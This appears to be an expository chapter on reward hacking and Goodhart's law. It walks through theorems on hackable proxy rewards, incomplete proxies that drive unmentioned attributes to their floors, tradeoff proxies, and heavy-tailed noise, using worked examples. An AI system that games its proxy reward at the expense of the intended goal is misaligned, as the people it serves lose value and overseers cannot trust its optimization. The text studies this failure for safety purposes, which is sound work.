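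A policy can choose at random, and its return is then an average. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves along a line, where the true reward is a bell curve and the proxy reward is a step function. Suppose three positions, A, B and C, have true rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1. An agent that must pick a single position can't hack this proxy. But an agent that goes to A or C with equal probability averages 0.6 in true reward and 0.5 in proxy reward. If it switches to B, its proxy reward rises to 1 and its true reward falls to 0.4.

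This problem always arises if the robot can remember the past. To see why, suppose that a pair is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Some policy must then be best under both rewards, and some policy must be worst under both. The robot can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Under each reward, every other policy then has a score from 0 to 1, which is the λ at which the coin toss would do as well as that policy.

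When the true reward is (1, 1, 1) and the proxy is (1, 1, 0), a policy that cleans only the kitchen earns 1 out of a possible 3 in true return, so its place is 1/3. It earns nothing under the proxy, so its place there is 0. A policy that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6, and otherwise does nothing, has a place of 1/6 under both rewards. Switching from the kitchen policy to this random policy raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.33 and halves the true return from 1 to 0.5. Such a random policy exists whenever a policy's two places differ. If no policy's places differ, the two rewards are equivalent.

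### Theorem 1

In Theorem 1, Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies that contains an open set, and neither reward is trivial on that set, then the two are equivalent on it. This holds even though the policies in a Markov decision process depend only on the current state, so a robot that follows one can't remember a coin toss.

The proof moves from action probabilities to visit counts. Every policy in an open set takes every action with nonzero probability in every state, so it visits every state. Dividing the visit count of each action by the total for its state then recovers the policy's action probabilities, so policies and visit counts correspond one to one. Small changes to the action probabilities can shift the visit counts slightly in any direction that the environment allows. The number of independent directions, 2 for the vacuuming robot,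 is the number of states times one less than the number of actions.

Because returns are linear in visit counts, one can draw each reward as an arrow. A step in visit counts raises the return if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the arrow, and lowers it if the angle is greater. If two arrows point in different directions, some step is less than 90 degrees from one and more than 90 degrees from the other.

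For example, let the true reward be (1, 0) and the proxy (1, 0.1), which are less than 6 degrees apart. The step (−0.05, 1) changes the true return by −0.05 and the proxy return by −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05. Shrinking the step doesn't change either sign, so a small enough version fits inside any open set. Such a step exists unless the two reward vectors point in exactly the same direction.

This shows that the two rewards must rank policies the same way within a small region. Linearity extends the result to all other policies, because shrinking the difference between two distant policies until it fits inside the region doesn't change which end has the higher return under either reward. The proxy return must therefore be the true return multiplied by a positive number, possibly with a constant added.

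*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* states this result correctly in its main text but slightly overstates it in its abstract. The abstract allows an unhackable pair only if one of the rewards is constant, which leaves out equivalent rewards such as the charge of 9 for tipping.

Skalse and colleagues consider two ways to exclude policies that training is unlikely to produce, and the theorem still applies under both. One keeps only policies whose proxy return is within some amount ε of the best. The other keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take some action with at least a fixed probability δ below 1. Mixing a little randomness into the best policy in the first case, or into a deterministic policy in the second, gives a policy whose close neighbours are all still in the restricted set. Each restricted set therefore contains an open set, as does the set of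 policies close to any given starting policy.

With a penalty of 8.5 for tipping, the two rewards can rank policies differently even when both policies are close to the best. A robot that vacuums a dirty floor with probability 0.6 at each step, and never tips out the dust, gets a return of 8.44 under both rewards. A robot that vacuums a dirty floor at once, but tips out the dust with probability 0.1 at each step when the floor is clean, gets a proxy return of 8.67 and a true return of 8.26. Both policies are within 0.6 of the best possible proxy return.

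The definition has since led to a more general theorem that includes Theorem 1 as a special case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers a planner with the right reward but a wrong model of how its actions change the world. Returns aren't linear in the model's probabilities, so the argument with arrows in visit-count space doesn't work here. The new proof instead compares how the two returns change as the policy changes. It shows that either some small policy change raises one return and lowers the other, or the two returns rank all policies the same way.

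### Finite sets of policies

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on being able to change a policy slightly in any direction and stay within the policy set. This is impossible in a finite set, such as the deterministic policies of a finite Markov decision process. According to Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues, for every reward on a finite policy set there is a second reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the first, and the pair is unhackable.

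The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every preference. A preference has to become a tie before it can reverse, and the proof stops at the first tie. Suppose the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is (1, 1.5, 2), and we gradually lower the kitchen's value. The eight policies stay in the same order until the kitchen is worth 1.5, when the kitchen ties with the bedroom, and the attic plus the kitchen ties with the attic plus the bedroom. Stopping there gives the proxy (1, 1.5, 1.5), which no deterministic policy can hack. Just below 1.5, both preferences would reverse.

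*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the original Theorem 2. If there are only two policies, a proxy can put them in the same order, reverse them or tie them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The partner that the theorem guarantees therefore doesn't exist. The same problem arises whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, so the corrected theorem excludes that case.

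A full simplification is harder to find because it must also keep all of the goal's ties. Skalse and colleagues explore this in an environment with two states, 0 and 1. The program starts in either state with equal probability and chooses the next state at each step. The discount factor is 0.5. The table shows the visit counts of the four deterministic policies and their returns under one reward function, whose values are in the top row.

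| Policy | In 0, go to 0 | In 0, go to 1 | In 1, go to 0 | In 1, go to 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reward for each visit) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Always go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Four policies can come in 24 strict orders, but Skalse and colleagues found by computer that rewards can produce only 12 of them. The reason is that the returns of three policies determine the fourth. Whatever the rewards are,

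return of "always go to 1" = 1.5 × return of "stay" + 0.5 × return of "switch" − return of "always go to 0".

Suppose "always go to 0" has a return of zero and the other three policies have positive returns. The equation then makes the return of "always go to 1" more than 1.5 times that of "stay". No reward can therefore rank "always go to 0" lowest, "always go to 1" second lowest and "stay" third lowest.

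The equation also limits ties. The reward in the table ties "always go to 0" with "stay", so it simplifies a goal that ranks the four policies strictly in the order shown. But no reward can simplify that goal by tying "stay" with "always go to 1". The return of "always go to 0" would then be halfway between their shared return and that of "switch", but it has to be the lowest. Each of the 12 possible orders has exactly two non-trivial simplifications, each with one tie. If three policies tie, the fourth must tie with them.

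Theorem 3 gives a general test for whether a simplification exists. A simplification has to preserve every tie in true return, so its return can't change along the difference between the visit counts of any two tied policies. Let k be the number of independent directions among these differences, and let n be the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of all the policies differ. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when k ≤ n − 2. If only one direction is left over, the proxy's reward vector can only point the same way as the true reward's or the opposite way. If two are left over, it can rotate until two policies with different true returns tie under the proxy.

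In the two-state example, n is 2. A strict order has k = 0, so it passes the test. After one tie, k is 1 and no further simplification is possible. Skalse and colleagues state the test slightly differently, and their version is wrong here because it counts independent visit-count vectors instead of independent differences between them. That would make n equal 3 and allow a second tie, which contradicts their computer search.

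The test implies that a goal with many kinds of ties is hard to simplify. If a robot can go around an obstacle by several routes and the owner doesn't mind which, every simplification must also rank those routes equally. Each new kind of tie removes a direction in which the proxy could differ from the goal.

A set of policies can also be infinite and contain no open set, and Skalse and colleagues give only examples for this case. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy returns of 2, 0 and 0. If the robot can follow either A or any random mixture of B and C, the proxy is a simplification. If it can also mix A with C, it can follow A a quarter of the time and C the rest, for a return of 0.5 under both rewards. Switching from B to this mixture raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.5.

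These positive results offer designers little help. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* acknowledges that the proxy in Theorem 2 is essentially a slightly altered copy of the goal. A designer would need the true reward to construct this proxy, and wouldn't need a proxy if they could write that reward down.

### Direction, size and likelihood of loss

Hackability is symmetric, so swapping the true reward and the proxy doesn't change whether the pair is hackable, even though the owner wants only the true reward. If the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, switching to the policy with the higher proxy return lowers the true return. A definition that considered only switches that raise the proxy return would therefore be equivalent.

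The symmetry is a problem because some of these switches are very unlikely. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would have a high true return and a low proxy return. Skalse and colleagues point out that the robot wouldn't discover how to do this while learning to wash dishes, so nobody needs to worry that it will later abandon the solution to raise its proxy return. They worry more about simple behaviors with a low proxy return and a high true return, which a robot might learn early in training. This would lead people to trust the proxy before further optimization made things worse.

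The definition also does not depend on the size of the loss. Take the true reward (1, 0) and the proxy (1, 0.1) again. If the available visit counts filled a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the best point under the proxy would have a true return of 0.995, compared with a maximum of 1. If the robot instead had to choose between the points (1, 0) and (0, 100), the proxy returns would be 1 and 10, and the true returns 1 and 0. The pair is hackable in both environments, although optimizing the proxy loses almost none of the true return in the first and all of it in the second.

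Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a disagreement only if it lowers true return by more than ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar idea for planners with wrong world models, but requires both returns to differ by more than ε. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 1%. With ε = 1, the paper's formula guarantees that no such disagreement exists if 1/(1 − γ) is at most 11, where γ is the discount factor. This condition holds for γ = 0.9, which gives 10, but not for γ = 0.99, which gives 100.

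The reasoning behind this guarantee also applies when the proxy reward is wrong. If the proxy and true returns of every policy are within b of each other, one policy can't beat another by more than b under the proxy and lose to it by more than b under the true reward. Designers may not be able to meet that condition. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports that in many realistic cases a proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

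Their more basic objection is that the negative of the goal counts as hackable, but few people would call the result of optimizing it reward hacking, because nobody would have thought it a reasonable proxy. They also call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and prefer to judge both the proxy and the outcome against a base policy.

The largest gap between Theorem 1 and practice is that the theorem doesn't account for how likely a loss of true return is. With the rewards (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), only about 3% of the directions that raise the proxy return lower the true return, and the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises the true return. A training method that usually follows a direction close to the steepest one could raise the proxy return a lot before it lowers the true return. Theorem 1 treats this proxy the same as one for which half of the directions are harmful. Skalse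 and colleagues propose weighting each disagreement by the probability that training will encounter it, but they don't say how to estimate that probability. They also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who optimized flawed proxies in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and that nobody can therefore safely optimize them. The first claim is reasonable if the theorem's conditions hold, since a learned reward is unlikely to match the goal exactly. The second doesn't follow because, as they admit, a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the second claim, is to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and then check the policy itself before deploying it.

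## Incomplete proxies: when leaving something out guarantees loss

A hackable pair of rewards makes a loss possible, but training may never produce one. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) looked for conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy always ends in a loss, whatever route the optimizer takes. Their theorem covers fewer environments than Skalse and colleagues' theorem, but its conclusion is stronger.

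They compare the designer of an AI system to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. Economists know a similar problem from contracts, which can't provide for every situation because the people who write them overlook some situations, find others too costly to describe and couldn't enforce terms about the rest.

### The attribute model

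In this model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, each measuring one attribute that the designer cares about. The goal is the designer's utility, which rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The proxy depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of them. The remaining attributes are called unmentioned attributes.

A state is possible only if its attributes fit within a shared budget, such as money, time or attention, and each attribute is at or above its lower bound, or floor. Formally, a cost function C rises with every attribute, and a state s is within the budget only if C(s) ≤ 0.

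Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an optimizer, which they call the robot, that gradually moves the world from one possible state to another. Their only other assumption about its route is that it eventually brings the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest possible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state couldn't have been the best one for the proxy. They call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be a bad one.

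### A recommender system that trades away diversity

Their main example is a system that chooses which posts or videos to show people. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

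This constraint fits the model only if the floors are at zero or above. A negative number has a positive square, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. The following illustration therefore adds a floor of zero. It also adds a starting point, with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and a route that keeps the two values in each pair equal.

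| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy first raises utility to 20, the highest value the budget allows. Utility then falls, slowly at first, but by almost 2 points as the proxy rises by its last 0.14. By then, another unit of revenue uses a lot of budget, while giving up the last bit of diversity frees very little, so the robot has to sacrifice a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue.

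Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted utility for every pair of attributes the designer could have put in the proxy, and each time utility ended below its starting value. But this depends on where the system starts. If all four attributes had started at 3, for a utility of 12, the same proxy would have raised utility to 14.1. The loss is also limited, since final utility under this proxy is never below 14.1.

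### Loss without limit

A second constructed example has no such limit. Utility is s₁ + s₂, the constraint is exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) ≤ 2, and the proxy is s₁ alone. The world starts at (0, 0), the best possible state. The table shows how high the robot can raise s₁ as it lowers s₂.

| s₂ | Highest possible s₁ (the proxy) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.490 | −0.51 |
| −2 | 0.623 | −1.38 |
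| −5 | 0.690 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.693 | −9.31 |

The proxy can never gain more than about 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Lowering s₂ from −5 to −10 raises the proxy by only 0.003, but the robot optimizes only the proxy, so it keeps lowering s₂ until it reaches the floor. If the floor is −1,000, utility ends up near −999.

Theorem 2 gives the general condition for this kind of loss. For any incomplete proxy and any utility level u, however low, fully optimizing the proxy brings utility down to u or below if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. In the example, a floor of −10.7 is low enough to guarantee a utility below −10.

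The condition is called compactness. For every u, the set of states that are within the budget and have a utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. This roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is over the budget or has a utility below u. The example meets the condition. Neither attribute can exceed 0.693, so if utility is at least −10, neither can be below −10.693.

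Because this set is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy value. From that state, if the floors allow it, the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute a bit more and raise one in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than anything in the set, so it must lie outside the set, where utility is below u. A robot that fully optimizes the proxy therefore ends up with utility below u.

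Compactness is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every incomplete proxy. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical critique of the model, gives an example that lacks compactness. Utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Every unit the robot moves from x to y raises utility by 1, so it can drive x to its floor without doing any harm. If the proxy were x instead, every unit moved from y to x would lower utility by 1. Without compactness, whether optimizing the proxy causes loss depends on which attribute the designer left out.

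### Diminishing returns

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain compactness in terms of an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it, or marginal utility divided by marginal cost. Sensitivity can fall as an attribute grows because extra units matter less to the designer (decreasing marginal utility) or because they use more of the budget (increasing opportunity cost).

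They prove that compactness holds under three conditions. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows and must approach zero. Utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Cost must always rise at or above some minimum rate.

Skalse and colleagues remark that the result applies only to environments with decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. They are right that it doesn't cover every environment, but either condition can be enough. In the exponential example, each extra unit of s₁ or s₂ adds exactly 1 to utility, and only the cost of a unit increases. With a utility of −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂) and a budget of s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, the cost of a unit never changes, but compactness still holds because each extra unit adds less utility than the last. If there are at least two attributes and both utility and cost are linear, compactness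 always fails.

The three conditions are not necessary either. The exponential example violates the last one, because the cost of raising s₂ approaches zero as s₂ falls.

The two theorems hardly overlap. In the finite Markov decision processes that Skalse and colleagues study, rewards have a minimum value and are discounted over time, so no policy's return can fall without limit. Theorem 2 therefore can't establish unlimited loss there, while hackability covers losses of any size, including trivial ones.

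### Holding the rest fixed, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the setup prevent the loss. For these results they keep the compactness assumption and also assume that utility is concave and cost is convex, which rules out increasing returns.

One remedy is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. As its proxy, the designer gives it the true utility function with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their starting values. The proxy then equals utility in every state the robot can reach, so increasing the proxy also increases utility.

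This remedy does not help in the recommender example. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the squares of revenue and engagement can add up to at most 2, so the starting values of 1 and 1 are already the best choice. Holding the rest fixed prevents the fall to 14.1 but also the rise to 20. Building a robot that preserves a long list of attributes nobody has written down would also be hard. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalizing changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the problem to remain difficult.

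The other remedy is for the designer to inspect the world at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. This does not guarantee safety against the worst possible robot, which could raise revenue slightly and destroy most of the diversity before the first inspection, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which gives up unmentioned attributes only as much as raising the proxy requires.

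With an efficient robot, the designer should put the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy. If these are strictly more sensitive than all the others, any small change that raises the proxy also raises utility. In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer's original proxy was the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop the robot. If the robot has already raised revenue and engagement to 6 and lowered diversity and well-being to 3.74, the second pair is now more sensitive and should replace the first in the proxy.

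This approach works only if the robot is slow enough that the proxy doesn't become outdated between inspections, and it can also stop short of the best state. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are each at 4 and well-being is at 7.21, for a utility of 19.2. Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so the theorem doesn't support any proxy that mentions only two.

Combining the remedies solves this problem. At each inspection, the designer puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds all the others fixed. From the original starting point, the designer could begin with revenue and diversity. The robot would move both to 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. The designer would then choose engagement and well-being, and the robot would move both to 5, which raises utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges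 to a best possible state if the assumptions behind both remedies hold.

Neth objects that it also needs information the designer doesn't have. The designer must be able to measure every attribute, because any of them may enter the proxy at some point. The designer must also measure how true utility changes in order to work out the sensitivities. But people use proxies because they can't measure these things. If they could, they might as well optimize utility directly.

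He suggests a less demanding rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. The designer needs to know only whether utility is rising or falling, though even this is hard to tell if harm appears late or has some other cause. The robot also has to let people switch it off. The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, since utility may fall from the first step, as it does in the exponential example.

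### What the model demands of the world

Neth also has two objections to compactness. One is that it doesn't ensure a loss, because the floors may be too high. He gives an example where compactness holds, utility is x + y, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, both floors are zero, and the proxy is x. The robot ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. This is a loss for a designer who started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a gain for one who started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

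Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible level. If utility can't fall below some level, every state has at least that much utility, so the set in the definition extends without limit toward lower attribute values. Neth compresses the utility in his example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. The robot still ends in the same corner, but Theorem 2 no longer applies. Whether a loss counts as unlimited therefore depends on the numbers people assign to outcomes as well as on how they rank them.

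Neth proposes two conditions that don't have this problem. *Minimal Balance* requires that every best possible state has some unmentioned attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, the robot then can't settle in a best state. *Actual Balance* requires that the starting state has some unmentioned attribute above its floor and is better than every possible state in which that attribute is at its floor. When both hold of the starting state, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

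The recommender example meets the first condition, since the best state has all attributes at 5, but not the second, Actual Balance. With either well-being or diversity alone at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77, utility would be 17.3, more than the starting value of 16. The designer still ends up worse off because the robot drives both attributes to zero, so Actual Balance is enough for a loss but not necessary. Neither condition indicates how soon the loss will come.

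The shared budget is a strong assumption because it makes every attribute compete with every other. If a happy community attracted more advertisers, the robot would have a reason to protect well-being even if its reward left well-being out. The household robot that gets no reward for the kitchen doesn't fit the model either, since leaving the kitchen dirty doesn't help it clean the attic.

Theorem 2 also assumes that the robot optimizes the proxy as far as possible, and the recommender example shows how much this matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for AI systems that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes. They establish conditions under which a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe, although simple or even random behavior would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount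 avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

### Proxies that mention everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that putting every attribute in the proxy isn't enough to avoid the problem. They study *tradeoff proxies*, which rise with every attribute the designer cares about but may weight the attributes incorrectly relative to each other. Neth had pointed out that the original model doesn't cover such proxies.

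Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if unlimited optimization brings expected utility down to η or below, whatever the initial probabilities of different states and whichever optimizer is used. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Under their assumption that the possible attribute values are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on this frontier has a utility of η or less.

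In the recommender example, one such state has revenue at 10 and everything else at zero, for a utility of 10. Some proxy that rewards all four attributes therefore leads to a worse result than the 14.1 from leaving two out. A simple weighted sum comes close to this state. If revenue has a weight of 100 and each other attribute a weight of 1, the robot ends with revenue just under 10 and the others at about 0.1, for a utility of 10.3.

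The new theorem shows only that some tradeoff proxies are bad. A proxy that gave all four attributes equal weight would lead to the best possible state. Theorem 2 is stronger here because it shows that every incomplete proxy is bad when the floors are low enough. But the new theorem also covers utilities with a lowest level, which compactness excludes.

Mentioning every attribute does provide some protection, because the robot ends on the Pareto frontier, where it can't improve one attribute without lowering another. It would never choose the state with all four attributes at zero, for example. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if that state is on the frontier. Cross and colleagues find that this can happen but consider it unnatural.

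They also study proxies that are right about almost every state. In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. The human rates the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The system's ratings are the same except that it rates the crash 1. One error is enough for a catastrophe in any finite world where people rate some states above others but none as a perfect 1. If people rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings, it takes one more error than there are perfect states.

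In a continuous world, a proxy can be catastrophic no matter how rarely it differs from human values by more than a small amount. Cross and colleagues construct such a proxy by adding a narrow spike at the worst state, but admit it isn't a natural one. Their results don't show how likely training is to produce a similar proxy. To estimate that, they would need to know how probable each proxy is. They consider assuming that simpler proxies are more likely, but the answer would then depend heavily on the measure of simplicity. For now, they favor limiting optimization, for example with quantilizers.

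### Which Goodhart category?

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as linking Goodhart's law to AI's effects on humanity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite the four-way taxonomy but don't place their own result in it, and no single category fits it.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, summarize regressional failures as those in which the difference between the proxy and the goal is important. That would include omission, but also nearly every other kind of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant's model is narrower, because their discrepancy is random noise. In the recommender example, the discrepancy is minus the sum of diversity and well-being. It isn't noise, because it rises steadily from −14 to 0 as the robot raises the proxy.

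The extremal category fits the recommender better. Utility rises with the proxy until the proxy reaches 10, and a designer who had seen only lower values would have no reason to expect utility to fall after that. Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of mistake to extrapolating beyond one's data. The exponential example has the same kind of omission, but the robot starts from the best possible state and does harm with its first step, before anything extreme has happened.

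Omission can also lead to a causal failure. Suppose sites with high revenue tended to have happy communities because larger budgets helped both, and the designer therefore chose revenue as a proxy. Picking the site with the most revenue would probably work well, but raising revenue on a single site with a fixed budget would take resources away from the community. Neth suggests that Theorem 1 explains why such correlations disappear under optimization pressure, since the robot pushes whatever the proxy leaves out to its minimum.

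Omission is therefore a flaw in the proxy itself, while the taxonomy classifies the ways a proxy's relationship with the goal breaks down. Unlike the four categories, the attribute model also lets us predict which attributes will be damaged, namely those that the proxy omits and that compete for resources with the ones it includes.

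## Weak and strong Goodhart: how the error's tail decides the outcome

A proxy that leaves out something people value is systematically wrong. Random noise, the taxonomy's regressional category, can also do harm, and how much depends on how often the noise takes very large values.

The tail of a distribution is its far end. A normal distribution has a light tail, with fewer than one value in a million lying more than five standard deviations from the mean. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common. In a power law, the standard example, doubling a threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by a fixed number, such as 4, however high the threshold is.

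### One goal, three kinds of noise

Suppose half of all options are good (G = 1) and half are worthless (G = 0). The proxy is M = G + ξ, where the noise ξ is independent of G, and we keep only the options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold m. The table shows the average G among the options kept, which equals the share that are good. The power-law noise exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1, the exponential noise exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and the normal noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

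| Threshold m | Power-law noise | Exponential noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.73 | almost 1 |

A good option passes the threshold m if its noise exceeds m − 1, while a worthless one needs noise above m. The ratio of these two chances gives the odds that a passing option is good. At a threshold of 10, the chances under power-law noise are 1/81 and 1/100, so the odds are only 1.23 to 1. Under exponential noise, the odds are e to 1, about 2.7 to 1, at every threshold from 1 up. Under normal noise, the odds at a threshold of 10 are about 15,000 to 1, because an error above 9 is that much more likely than an error above 10.

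When the error follows a power law, a proxy value of 100 almost certainly comes from a large error, and an option with a true value of 1 is hardly more likely to have produced it than an option with a true value of 0.

### Correlation among the best-scoring options

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They keep the fraction α of options with the highest proxy values and examine how the correlation between goal and proxy among those options changes as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation falls to about zero, so that further optimization is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that further optimization is harmful.

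They measure how good the proxy looks at the start by the noise-to-signal ratio ε, the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. Because the discrepancy and the goal are independent, the correlation between proxy and goal over all options is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²). A small ε therefore means a high correlation, whatever the shape of the tail.

When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero once selection is strict enough, and the average goal stops changing. This is because exponential noise is memoryless, meaning that its expected excess over a threshold is the same however high the threshold is. In the example above, good and worthless options that pass the threshold both have an average proxy value of m + 1. Among the options that pass, the exact score gives no information about quality.

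If the goal and the noise are both normal, the correlation also approaches zero, but extremely slowly, and it never turns negative. If the correlation is 0.99 over all options, it is still about 0.7 among the top one in 50 billion. The average value of the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

With power-law noise, however, and a goal spread between 0 and 1, the correlation between goal and measure among the selected options becomes negative as selection tightens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the noise by the exponent β at which its density falls, x^(−β), and assume that β is greater than 3, since otherwise the variance is infinite and the correlation is undefined. (The noise in the example has β = 3, just outside their theorem.) The correlation can fall to about −1/2 when β is near 4, and it then climbs back toward zero as selection tightens further. The average goal rises at first,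 then falls back to where it started.

The correlation turns negative because power-law errors above a given level have an average proportional to that level. In the example, errors above x average 2x. At a threshold of 10, worthless options that pass have an average proxy value of 20. Good options have a true value of 1, so they need an error of only 9 to pass, and their average proxy value is 1 + 18 = 19. Among the options kept, a higher proxy value therefore tends to indicate a lower true value.

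A heavy tail in the noise does no such harm if the goal's tail is heavier. When both follow power laws and the goal's falls more slowly, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, and optimizing harder keeps helping. When the noise's tail is much heavier, the correlation turns negative, though this may happen only under very strong optimization. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, where the goal's density falls as g^(−7), the noise's as x^(−3.5) and ε is 1/256, the harm begins only around the top one in four million options.

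### Is regressional error harmless?

In the taxonomy's regressional model, the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant assumed was normally distributed. Garrabrant's advice to choose the option with the highest proxy value fails if the noise follows a power law. In the example, an option has an 89% chance of being good if its proxy value is just above 2, 58% if it is 10, and 51% if it is 100. The highest proxy value among a million options is typically around 1,000, so someone who follows the advice has only slightly more than a 50% chance of choosing a good option, far less than with an option just above 2.

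This failure could be classed as extremal or regressional. The relationship between proxy and goal changes at high values, as in an extremal failure, so someone who had only seen scores up to 2 would expect the wrong thing at 100. But the same equation and the same noise apply at every score. If the failure counts as extremal, a noisy proxy's category depends on how thick the error's tail is, which the taxonomy doesn't mention. If it counts as regressional, that category's main remedy can be bad advice. In either case, the taxonomy needs an extra condition, which the theorems provide.

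If regressional noise is independent of the goal, it can't make selection by a threshold worse than choosing at random, however heavy its tail. A better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass a given threshold, so the average goal value among the options kept is never lower than the average over all options. Independent noise can still erase everything that moderate selection gained and waste the effort spent searching, but any larger loss requires an error that is related to the goal.

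### A rule of thumb for how hard to select

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection may be counterproductive when the selected fraction is smaller than a threshold that depends on the correlation between proxy and goal. By their reckoning, selection should go no further than the top 49% when the correlation is 0.9, and no further than the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

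The rule assumes heavy-tailed noise. With normal noise, further selection never starts to lower the average goal. Few measures used in hiring or admissions have a correlation of even 0.9, so these figures look alarming if the noise in those measures is heavy-tailed. Even then, the rule is cautious. The table below uses a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, power-law noise with β = 3.5 (the value in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's graphs) and an overall correlation of 0.9.

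| Share of options kept | Average goal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 49% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 0.63 |

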